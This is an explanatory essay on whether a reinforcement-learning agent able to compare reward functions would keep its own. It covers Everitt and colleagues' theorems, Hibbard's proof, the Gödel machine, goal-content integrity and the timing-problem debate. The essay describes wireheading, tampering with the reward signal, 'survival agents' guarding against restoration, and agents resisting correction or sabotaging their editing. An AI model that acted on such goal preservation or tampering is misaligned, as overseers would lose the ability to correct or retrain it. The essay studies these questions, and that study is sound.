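# Whether an agent that can compare reward functions would choose to keep its own

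## What it means to compare one's own reward function with others

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from numerical scores. A *reward function* assigns these scores to what happens, and the designers build or train the agent to score highly. A chess program's reward function, for instance, might return 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Ordinarily, the program chooses moves and has no control over the function.

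An agent that understood itself well enough could see that its reward function, whether written as code or produced by training, might have been different. Once it can describe some alternatives, it can compare them with its own function and ask which would be best to have. To answer, it needs an *evaluative standard*, meaning whatever it uses to rank the reward functions it could have. The most readily available standard is its own reward function, which is itself one of the functions being compared. Could such an agent have grounds for judging that it should keep its original function, and would that judgement hold up as the agent changed?

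Much theoretical work assumes from the start that an agent's reward function will not change. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which studies agents with randomly drawn goals, makes the "standard" assumption that they are "certain that their utilities will not change over time". This assumption is harmless for an agent that cannot alter itself, but it excludes an agent that can choose among reward functions.

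### The basic terms

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the question. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and the environment returns a percept. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on the history. A *utility function* u maps histories to numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent's total utility is the sum of γ^(t−1)·u over the steps t, where γ is a discount factor.

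A reward function is a special case of a utility function. Each percept then has two parts, an observation and a reward r, and the utility of a history is the last reward received. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) starts from the same definitions but argues that designers should compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He illustrates the difference with his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cares about their happiness. He would therefore avoid a trick that fed him false sightings of happy dogs.

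A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines an instrumental goal causally, as an event that the agent can bring about and that in turn raises the reward the agent observes.

*Self-modification* is an action by which an agent changes its own future policy or utility function. In the 2016 model, every action has two components, a move in the world and a choice of the next step's utility function from a set U. The agent that exists after the choice is the *successor*. To keep its present function, the agent must choose it again from U at every step. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that allowing any modification at any time overstates what a real agent could do. They also stipulate that utility functions depend only on what happens in the world, not on modifications.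 A function therefore cannot assign value to its own preservation, and any reason the agent has to keep it must come from what the successor would do.

### Function, signal and learned values

People use "the original reward" for the reward function, for the signal it returns, and for whatever goals a trained system has acquired. An agent could keep one of these and lose the others.

A small grid world from the 2019 paper shows the difference between the reward function and the reward signal. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want it to gather diamonds, but they mistakenly implemented a function that rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects the function. Other tiles let the agent flip the function's parameters itself. An agent that maximises the signal flips them so that both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collects everything.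 An agent that judges outcomes by its current function, and foresees how a change would alter its later behaviour, avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. The instruction "Stay true to your original reward" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean rewriting the function or protecting it, and neither leads to the behaviour the designers intended.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reward in training is best understood as what shapes an agent's motives, and that the agent need not be aiming at it. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, which were mostly about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no existing motive to seize it, and it can foresee that if it came to care only about button presses, it would stop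 putting trash away. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without a built-in model for planning. He also said in the essay that he had not analysed what happens when a language model already trained on text is then trained with reinforcement learning.

Byrnes had already discussed the other kind of agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His agent plans using a model of itself and the world, but it cannot query its reward function and only observes the rewards it receives. Whenever a reward differs from the prediction, a simple updating process changes how much the agent desires whatever it is thinking about at the time, such as candy or friends. Once the desire for candy predicts the reward correctly, the updates stop. If the agent later learns that certain brain signals predict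 the same reward, this does not make it desire the signals themselves. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to have some desire for reward itself, among many other desires.

His agent may also become aware of the process that edits it, and could then want to help or sabotage that process. He expects sabotage by default, since most desires are better served if nobody edits them. But he says he would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, while he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually stopped him loving his children. People evidently don't defend all their desires equally, so whether an agent would keep its original values may depend on which value is being edited.

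Experiments show that the values an agent learns can differ from its reward function. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that a trained agent often does not adopt its reward function as its effective utility function, especially when conditions change after training. If the coin agent could read its own training code and decided to be faithful to the reward function it found there, it would be adopting a goal it had never had.

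### Paperclips, cakes and a constant

Suppose that an agent's reward function, reward signal and learned values all coincide, which makes the comparison simplest. In this invented example, the agent makes paperclips under function A, which returns the number of paperclips divided by 100. It can keep A, adopt function B, which returns the number of cakes divided by 100, or adopt a constant function that always returns 1. It correctly predicts what its successor would produce under each function.

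| Option | What the successor makes | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by the successor's own function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 90 clips, 0 cakes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Adopt B | 5 clips, 80 cakes | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adopt the constant | nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scored by A, keeping A comes first by a wide margin, but scored by B, it is worth nothing and adopting B comes first. If each option is scored by the function the successor would have, adopting the constant function comes first, because that function gives full marks even to an empty workshop.

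The three columns are based on the same facts about clips and cakes. The agent already knows every consequence of its options, so more knowledge would not help it rank them until it picks a column. Adding the columns together would not settle the ranking either, because dividing by 100 was arbitrary, and a function that gave ten points per cake would outweigh the one that counts clips.

A reward function does not always favour itself. A and B each come first by their own scores here only because of what the successors happen to make. If the cake-making successor had produced 95 clips as a by-product, the agent would have had a reason under A to adopt B. The constant function gives all three options a score of 1, so an agent that already had it would have no reason for or against going back to paperclips.

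### Where a standard could come from

The scores can come from the agent's current function or from the function its successor will have. Everitt and colleagues show in their 2019 paper that these two options differ by a single subscript. Write R(S; Θ) for the reward that a function with parameters Θ gives to a state S. An agent choosing at time k can add up R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t, which scores each state by the function in force when it arrives, or R(S_t; Θ_k), which scores every state by the function in force at the moment of choice. Changing that subscript moves the paperclip agent from the last column of the table to the column headed A. The 2016 paper contains theorems about both rules, and the results differ as sharply as the table suggests.

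If an agent judges a change to its reward function by the function its successor would have, no function can score higher than one that always returns 1, the maximum. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that makes its utility function return 1 from then on. The successor's function gives this move a perfect score, regardless of how the chess game goes. There is still some case for using the successor's function, since the successor will live with the result.

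A standard might also come from outside both functions. It could be the designers' intentions, a method for comparing functions that privileges none of them, or reasons for thinking that some things are worth pursuing and others are not. With any of these, the agent could defend A on grounds other than already having it. But it is difficult to show why the agent should accept an outside standard, and a recent formal model makes this unusually clear.

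Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that selects its own reward function. At the lower level, the agent faces ordinary tasks, each with a goal state and a reward of 1 for being in that state. At the upper level, a second policy picks the goal. The upper level needs its own value function, which Gershman calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's internal state. He concedes that, in the narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as "good" as any other, but he prefers some on intuitive grounds. For example, the agent should cover many goals and move on quickly from those it has achieved, and self-deception should be hard. The concern about self-deception is another form of the constant function problem. Gershman asks what stops agents that choose their own reward functions from entering a "perpetual bliss" in which every state is infinitely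 rewarding.

He proposes ranking goals by expected prediction error, U = V − V̂, where V is the value the agent would actually get from pursuing a goal and V̂ is its estimate of that value. The constant function scores 0 because an agent that expects 1 and gets 1 has no prediction error. To extend the illustration, suppose that after long practice the agent correctly estimates the value of A, its original paperclip function, at 0.90, but estimates B at 0.50 when its true value is 0.80. Then A scores 0 and B scores 0.30, so on this measure the agent should drop its original function because it has mastered it.

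Gershman also offers a blend, V − (1 − α)·V̂, which gives ordinary value more weight as α rises from 0 to 1. With the same numbers, keeping A scores 0.90α and the constant scores α, so the constant beats A for every α above zero, and it also beats B once α passes 0.6. Only the pure version, where α is 0, fully protects against self-deception. Gershman suggests that differences in α might explain why some people are more prone to self-deception than others.

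For his purposes, rejecting mastered goals is a merit, because he wants agents that keep finding new ones. An agent devoted to paperclips would call it a defect. His criteria can't settle that disagreement, because they express an aim (broad, open-ended learning) that the paperclip agent doesn't share. The agent can ask why it should rank by prediction error, just as it asked why it should rank by A. Prediction error is one of many higher-order standards, and ranking those requires a further standard, which is also one of many. This regress threatens any attempt to justify the original function by appealing to a higher-order standard.

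The agent could stop at whatever standard it has. That ends the questioning, but an agent with a different standard could give the same reason for stopping at its own. Requiring a standard to rank itself first doesn't narrow things enough, since A and B both do. Gershman remarks that natural selection would cut blissful lives short, because a creature that enjoys being eaten does not last. That may explain which reward functions are still around, but it gives a well-protected agent no reason to care. To really end the regress, the agent would need a standard whose authority does not depend on anyone having adopted it, and philosophers have long disputed whether one exists.

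Gershman notes in a technical remark that his two-level system can be rewritten as a single-level one by counting the agent's internal state as part of the state of the world. This suggests that comparing reward functions at a higher level may not take the agent outside its own. On the single-level description, an agent that ranks A and B by a higher standard had that standard as its reward function all along, with A and B as settings within it. Whether the agent would keep this more complicated function is still an open question.

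### Judging consistently now and later

An agent judges consistently at one time if it scores every option by the same measure. The scores in column A are all calculated with one measure, while the measure used in the last column changes from row to row. Consistency over time is a stronger requirement because later rankings must agree with earlier ones.

An agent can meet the first demand and fail the second. In the grid world of the 2019 paper, an agent that always follows its current reward function may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If the function then switches to rewarding diamonds, the agent pushes the rocks out again to make room. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent, even though each step was the best one by the function the agent had at the time.

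The same thing can happen to the paperclip agent, because "score by the current function" refers to whichever function is installed at the time. On Monday that is A, and the agent decides to keep A. If a programmer installs B overnight, the same rule leads Tuesday's agent to keep B, by a score of 0.80 to 0. If the rule named A specifically, Tuesday's agent would try to get A back, provided that it still followed the rule, but the overnight change may well have removed the rule along with A.

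An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to act on Monday. Omohundro argued in 2008, as Everitt and colleagues report, that agents will want to preserve their reward functions so that their future actions also serve those functions. *Goal preservation* is the claim that a rational agent will tend to keep its final goal because keeping it serves that goal. A feature has *reflective stability* if an agent able to change itself would choose to keep it. Function A has reflective stability on Monday, and B has it on Tuesday if the programmer makes the change before the agent can prevent it.

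## Judging every option by the current reward function

An agent that scores every option by its current reward function needs only a forecast of its successor's behavior to decide whether to change that function. Several writers have argued that such an agent will normally keep its function. The argument began in 2003 as a design rule for a hypothetical program, and by 2016 it had become a theorem.

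### The argument for goal preservation

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its own code. It runs a routine for acting in the world alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, environment, starting code and utility function. The machine makes a rewrite when the search finds a proof that making it now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. If the code is left alone, the search continues, so the comparison already accounts for better rewrites that it might find later.

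A Gödel machine can rewrite even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Without such a proof, it keeps the old one. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. So a Gödel machine that never changes its function may simply have failed to prove that another is better, without having shown anything in favour of its own.

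In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) turned the design rule into a prediction that almost all sufficiently advanced systems, whatever their design, would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, explains the reasoning. When a system changes its own code, it changes everything it will do afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it forever, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a small error in its goals would, from its present point of view, make it behave badly forever. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to write its goals down clearly so that later versions, which will also rewrite themselves, can stay faithful to them. Omohundro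 imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, so that it actively works against its old goal.

This reasoning assumes that the agent has a definite utility function to protect. Omohundro supports that assumption by arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without being better off. A self-improving system would look for such flaws in itself and remove them if the repair took few enough resources, and in the limit it would behave as if it maximised a single utility function.

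In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) is more cautious about a closely related argument concerning beliefs. An agent with incoherent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it loses little by staying incoherent if it expects to meet no bookmakers or refuses all bets. The same may be true of preferences, in which case some capable agents might never have a single reward function to preserve.

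Bostrom calls his version of the preservation argument goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to act for its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their goals.

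He adds that keeping its goal may matter more to a software agent than surviving. An agent that can copy itself or move between machines need not care which copy is running, as long as some copy is still working towards the goal.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard had to show that an agent with one of his model-based utility functions would not replace it with one that let the agent delude itself.

In his model, a policy does two jobs. Given the history h, it returns the next action and also the policy that the agent will use from then on. If policy π returns action a and successor π′, its value is

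v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha)

where ha is the history with a added. The value after an action is the average over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. Hibbard's agent, π\*, picks at every history the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. His Proposition 4 is that π\* always picks π\* again. He assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict gain.

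The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some history the agent could take an action and install a policy π′ that scored strictly higher than anything it could get by keeping π\*. Then π′ would also score higher than π\* after that same action. Both scores are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities, so π′ must still score higher after at least one observation. The utility already earned by then is the same for both, so the difference must come from the next pair π′ picks, which consists of an action and a further successor. But π\* picks the pair with the highest value, so π′ cannot score higher.

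Hibbard concludes that the agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discount factor. He argues that the agent can still improve its forecasts of the world, although the proposition might seem to prevent this. It improves its predictive model by looking back at what has happened, and this kind of learning is already part of the framework. It can't judge a better model by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model to do so. Everitt and colleagues treat learning similarly in their 2016 paper. A standard learning algorithm may respond differently to the same situation from one day to the next, but they don't count this as self-modification, because the algorithm always follows the same rule for choosing actions from whole histories.

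### Three ways to value a modification

In the 2016 model, an action at time t also selects the next step's utility function, u_(t+1). The successor uses that function to choose its own next action, so by choosing a function, the agent chooses how its successor will behave. A second version of the model lets the agent choose the next policy directly.

Everitt and colleagues compare agents that differ in how they value an action. In the formulas below, the agent is deciding at time t and evaluating step k. The history up to step k is h_k, the agent's current policy is π, and the action at step k would install the policy π_(k+1). E is the average over what the agent expects to observe, and V is the value of everything after step k.

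| Agent | Value of an action at step k |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ u_(k+1)(h_k) + γ·V(h_k; π) ] |
| Ignorant | E[ u_t(h_k) + γ·V_t(h_k; π) ] |
| Realistic | E[ u_t(h_k) + γ·V_t(h_k; π_(k+1)) ] |

A *hedonistic agent* scores each step by the reward function it will have just after that step. An *ignorant agent* scores every step by its current reward function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions, regardless of how it modifies itself. A *realistic agent* also scores every step by its current reward function, but it predicts the future using the policy that would actually choose its actions.

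The ignorant and realistic values both sum γ^(k−t)·u_t(h_k) over all steps from k = t onwards. They differ only in the probabilities that the agent gives to the histories. The hedonistic value uses u_(k+1) in place of u_t.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by applying its initial function, u_1, to the histories that actually occur. They state that this assumes u_1 captures what the designers want.

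### The chess agent's choice

The three valuations differ widely for their chess agent, which can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 forever. In this example with invented numbers, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent expects a utility of 0.6 per step from playing as well as it can. If it types the command, it still makes its usual good move on that step. From the next step on, its successor values every move equally and plays carelessly, which is worth only 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

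| Agent | Keep the function | Switch to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches immediately, because it then credits itself with a full 1 at every step, for a total score of 10. If it kept its function for one more move and then switched, it would score 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6.

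The ignorant agent rates the options equally. It scores them by the right reward function, but it expects to keep earning 0.6 a step after typing the command because it ignores how the command would change the way it plays.

The realistic agent prefers to keep its function by a margin of 4.5, so in this example the goal-preservation argument gives it only a finite reason to do so. *Proper value learning through indifference* makes the same calculation for Gandhi. To agree to become a mass murderer, he should require compensation at least equal to the difference, by all of his current values, between the expected effects of Gandhi as he is and of Gandhi as a murderer. Likewise, the chess agent should accept the constant function if anyone could offer it more than 4.5 units of utility by its original function.

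The margin also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With these numbers, it equals γ × 0.5 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It shrinks to 0.5 when γ is 0.5 and grows to 49.5 when γ is 0.99. An agent that cared only about the present step would have no reason to keep its reward function, since changing it would do no damage until the next step. Omohundro's argument also relies on the long future that a change of goal would affect.

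### The theorems

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic row of the table. No utility function in the model can return more than 1, so no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. A policy that always installs the constant function reaches this maximum, whatever else it does in the world. As defined, the hedonistic agent also ignores how a new function would change its later actions, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds for a version that foresees those effects. The problem therefore comes from scoring each step by the function in use at that step.

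In the worst case, an agent that has made this switch may care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, so it guards against anyone who might restore the old function. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent and compare it to a computer virus. A milder possibility is that the agent is indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

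According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in which modification they make at one step. The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the environment depend only on what happens in the world, and the agent assumes that its present policy will choose every later action. It therefore predicts the same future whichever modification it makes. Such an agent has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and it may install a ruinous successor just because it has to pick something. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents built on the assumption that their actions can never affect the agent itself.

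By Theorem 16, if an agent's first policy, π_1, is optimal by the realistic valuation, then every later policy the agent installs will choose actions worth exactly as much, by u_1, as those π_1 would have chosen. This needs proof because π_1 chooses only the first action. Each later action comes from the policy that the previous action installed, and the model doesn't require that policy to optimize for u_1.

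The proof works along this chain by induction. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose a later policy still acts optimally by u_1 but is about to install a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The successor would do strictly worse than π_1 after that percept and could at best match it after any other. The agent's beliefs give every possible percept a nonzero probability, so the successor's average score is strictly lower than π_1's. The agent could have scored higher by making the same move in the world and installing π_1 instead. This contradicts the assumption that the later policy acts optimally.

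An argument in the paper's appendix helps explain why the ability to self-modify is worth nothing to such an agent. If we write down only what any chain of successors would do in the world in each circumstance, we get an ordinary policy that contains no modifications and has the same value as the chain. The best chain therefore can't do better than the best ordinary policy. An agent that follows that policy and reinstalls itself at each step already gets the highest possible value.

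This settles a case left over from the paperclip example. Adopting the cake function B scored higher under function A than keeping A did, because the cake-making successor would produce 95 clips and a successor that kept A would produce 90. That can happen only if the successor with A is a mediocre planner. In the 2016 model, a successor that kept A would have found the 95-clip plan.

### What Theorem 16 adds to Hibbard's result

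Hibbard's agent changes its policy only for a strict gain, a convention he defends by asking "why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" The assumption is natural, but his proof relies heavily on it. The proof shows that no alternative is ever strictly better, and under the convention the agent keeps its current policy when an alternative looks equally good.

In the chess example, the ignorant agent scores both options at 6. Under Hibbard's convention it would leave its function alone, and his proposition would hold for it. But it would do so only because of the tie-breaking rule, since it has no idea that the command would ruin its chess. Everitt and colleagues make this criticism when they note that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. In their terms, he shows that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, while Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy,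 including those that break ties at random. A realistic agent may install a different function when two options are tied, but options tie only if the successor would do equally well by u_1.

This guarantee is more useful to someone building an agent, because a designer who knows only that some optimal policy is safe still has to make sure that the agent ends up with that one. Schmidhuber's machine, in its usual form, rewrites itself only when it has proved a strict gain, but he also allows a relaxed form that makes a change as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The relaxed form does not leave its code alone by default when a change would make no difference, so its protection comes entirely from the axioms that describe that code.

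Theorem 16 also means that the utility function doesn't need a penalty for self-modification. Everitt and colleagues think such a penalty would be hard to get right, because some modifications are useful, such as one that saves computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. Omohundro doubted that penalties would work, because a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code would treat the revulsion as one more obstacle and might build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation.

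### How much the theorem proves

Everitt and colleagues call part of their result "nearly tautological". They define good performance as high expected utility by u_1 over the histories that actually occur, and they define a realistic agent as one that maximises exactly this, so its good performance is unsurprising. The more substantive part concerns the step from one policy to the next, and shows that an agent can hand over control repeatedly without losing its original aim.

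The behaviour survives the handovers, but the function itself may not. The chess agent could replace its function with one that halves every score. The successor would play the same moves, so the two options are tied under u_1, and the theorem allows the swap. Everitt and colleagues also mention that any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. The chess agent could therefore stop caring about wins and care only about doing what an ideal chess player with its history would do. Its games would look the same, and its original function would give it no reason to object. Strictly, Theorem 16 implies that an agent would keep its own reward function or adopt any other that led to equally good behaviour by the original.

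Even the agent's behaviour is guaranteed only along the path it actually takes. The theorem covers every percept the environment might send, including a surprising reply from the opponent, but not histories that contain actions the agent would never have chosen. An agent that always opens with a knight might install a successor that would play terribly after a pawn opening. Everitt and colleagues comment that this should never affect what the agent actually does, and within the model they are right. But if a hardware fault moved the pawn, the theorem would no longer guarantee how the successor played. The model also leaves out changes that other people make to the agent's function, just as Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot write to the agent's program.

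The agent must also know what its modifications would do. If the realistic chess agent wrongly believed that its successor would go on playing at 0.6 a step under the constant function, it would score the switch at 6 and be no better off than the ignorant agent. The problem is harder for real agents, which play imperfectly and so can gain from changing themselves. If an agent expects a patch to raise its play from 0.6 to 0.7 a step from the next move on, it values installing the patch at 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9, against 6 for doing nothing, and installs it. If the patch in fact wrecks its play, the true value of that decision was 1.5, even though the agent correctly judged its options by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the self-modifying consequences of its actions, and they describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

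A realistic agent may also remove features that its designers wanted it to have. Designers often make a learning agent occasionally act at random so that it does not get stuck with false beliefs about the world. The agent will usually expect these random actions to lower its utility, so it may modify itself to stop taking them. It will also resist correction of a badly specified reward function, a problem that designs for corrigible agents try to solve.

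### Keeping the function and seizing the signal

The chess agent can also get a perfect score by altering the chessboard program to send high rewards regardless of who is winning, because its original function returns whatever reward arrives through the text interface. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not prevent this.

Suppose the agent could tamper with the chessboard program to get a reward of 1 at every step from the next move on. With the earlier numbers and a correct forecast, this plan is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 by the agent's original function, compared with 6 for honest play. The realistic agent, which turned down the constant function because switching was worth only 1.5, would therefore tamper with the program. It would keep its original reward function but might never play another serious game of chess.

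In his talk, Omohundro traced the problem to how the designers write the function. A chess robot will have an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its function is to maximize that number, the robot can increase it directly without playing. He thought the problem does not arise if the function refers to actual games won in the world.

The Gödel machine has the same vulnerability. Its typical utility function is the expected sum of the rewards it receives as input. Schmidhuber mentions what he calls uninteresting environments, where the machine does best by repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible, to stimulate a pleasure centre. There it may delete most of its original software, including the part that searches for proofs, because this would be an improvement by its original utility function.

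Hibbard designed his model-based functions to avoid this problem, though he says he shows their success by two examples and has no general proof. His Proposition 4 also applies to other functions, so an agent that valued the incoming signal would keep its function, just as an agent with a well-made model-based function would.

### Why keeping a function is no evidence that it is a good one

Theorem 16 requires only that u_1 return numbers between 0 and 1 and depend only on what happens in the world, so u_1 could reward losing at chess. If an agent with that function expected to lose as reliably as the first agent wins, and if switching to the constant would reduce its losses as much as it would reduce the first agent's wins, it would compare 6 with 1.5 and keep its function by the same margin.

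Omohundro said in his talk that he did not care what the goal was. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. The preservation argument applies to an agent with either goal as readily as to one that cares about human welfare. The argument has exceptions. Omohundro observes that all of his depend on the function being physically stored in the world, which the assumptions of Theorem 16 rule out.

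An agent that judges every option by its current reward function can't treat its choice to keep that function as evidence that the function is good. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that its function is good. It then uses that function to score the alternatives, and chooses to keep it. It would almost certainly have made the same choice whether the function was good or bad, so it should still think the chance is one in ten. Everitt and colleagues admit that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

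The agent also could not judge more fairly by setting its reward function aside first. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no motivations would have no motivation to do anything, including learning what to value. The agent therefore needs some function in place before it can compare others, and Armstrong says most values would lead an agent to prevent any further update. This gives whichever function comes first an advantage unrelated to its merits.

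## Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that scores the whole future by its current reward function, so such an agent normally keeps that function. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their argument to cover rational agents in general, so it matters whether an agent that simply gave up its goal would be irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that such an agent would not be irrational.

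### The timing problem

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Goal preservation is usually included among these instrumental goals. Southan and colleagues argue that it should not be, because an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

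Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, when she still had the goal, and she had already abandoned the goal when she declined cake on Tuesday. So there seems to be no time at which she had the goal and failed to do what it required.

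The argument concerns *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, rather than *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do it by pressing a certain button. If reasons for action depend on what is really of value, he has no reason to start the war. But if he intends to press the button, his intentions are at least coherent.

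Southan and colleagues let their opponents appeal only to means-rationality because the convergence thesis usually comes with the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Someone who accepts both theses can't argue that an intelligent agent would keep its goal because it saw that the goal was good. Ends-rationality wouldn't help show that goals are stable either, since an agent that chose its ends for reasons could find reasons to drop them.

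In online discussion of the paper, Southan excluded two other reasons for keeping a goal. A person who believes that murder is wrong may have a moral reason not to become someone who murders, but the convergence thesis is supposed to hold whether or not there are moral truths. A person may also have a self-interested reason to keep a goal if their life would go worse without it, but some artificial agents might have no well-being, so this reason would not apply to them.

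### A permission and a tendency

Southan said in the discussion that the argument shows only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. Preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and Southan agreed that doing so is usually instrumentally rational. Southan also rejected a comparison with the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, which switch functions to earn a perfect score, whereas Ronya needn't gain anything by giving up her goal. Southan did not predict that AI systems would give up their goals.

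Southan and colleagues reject the claim that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals, but their argument doesn't refute it, because an agent can tend to do something it isn't required to do. If keeping a goal is useful and dropping it is merely allowed, we should expect an agent with no other motive to keep it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even if an agent's intrinsic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires. This bias doesn't imply that agents that choose otherwise are irrational.

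However, keeping a goal may be useful to an agent without being likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the timing paper in a footnote among works critical of instrumental convergence, but does not discuss its argument. He objects that even if staying switched on helps an agent with one of its goals, it may not help with its goals as a whole, because the agent may also value something that conflicts with its survival, such as respect for human preferences. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them. The same holds for preserving a goal. An agent that wants to paint walls, but wants much more to please its neighbours, may achieve its goals better overall if it stops wanting to paint.

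### What the instrumental requirement demands

Philosophers disagree about the form of the requirement to take the means to one's ends. On the *narrow-scope* reading, if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary for it, rationality requires you to intend the means. On the *wide-scope* reading, rationality requires only that you avoid the combination of intending the end, believing the means necessary and not intending the means.

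The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a man who intends to stay in power and believes that to do so he must intend to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing, which is hard to accept. On the wide-scope reading, he can comply by intending to kill his rival, giving up his belief that he has to, or ceasing to intend to stay in power.

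Critics of the wide-scope reading complain that it treats these ways of avoiding the forbidden combination as equally good. Someone who wants to get fit, dislikes exercise, and therefore stops believing that exercise is necessary has avoided the combination but has hardly reasoned well. The objection is much weaker against dropping the end, since we don't usually think people irrational for giving up an ambition that turns out to demand too much.

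The choice between the wide-scope and narrow-scope readings may matter less to the timing problem than it seems. The wide-scope reading appears to support the problem more naturally, because it counts dropping the end as a way of complying. But suppose that Ronya simply changes her mind, so that she intends to eat cake at one moment and doesn't at the next. She does nothing wrong on either reading, because on the narrow-scope reading the requirement lapses as soon as she no longer has the end, and on the wide-scope reading she never had the forbidden combination.

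Suppose instead that on Monday she does something that will remove the goal overnight. She still has the goal when she does this. If she also believes she must keep it to eat the cake, then she intends the end and not the means, and she is irrational on both readings. The result depends on whether the agent still has the goal when it makes the choice that will remove it. In the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent always does, because a change of function takes effect only at the next step.

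### Marian and the button

Southan and colleagues anticipate this worry and call it the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. They argue that abandoning a goal never causes an agent to fail at a goal it still has, because the failure happens only after the agent has given up the goal.

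A critic of the paper adapts one of its examples to describe Marian, whose goal is to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press it. According to the paper, she is never irrational, because on the first day she paints and on the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue.

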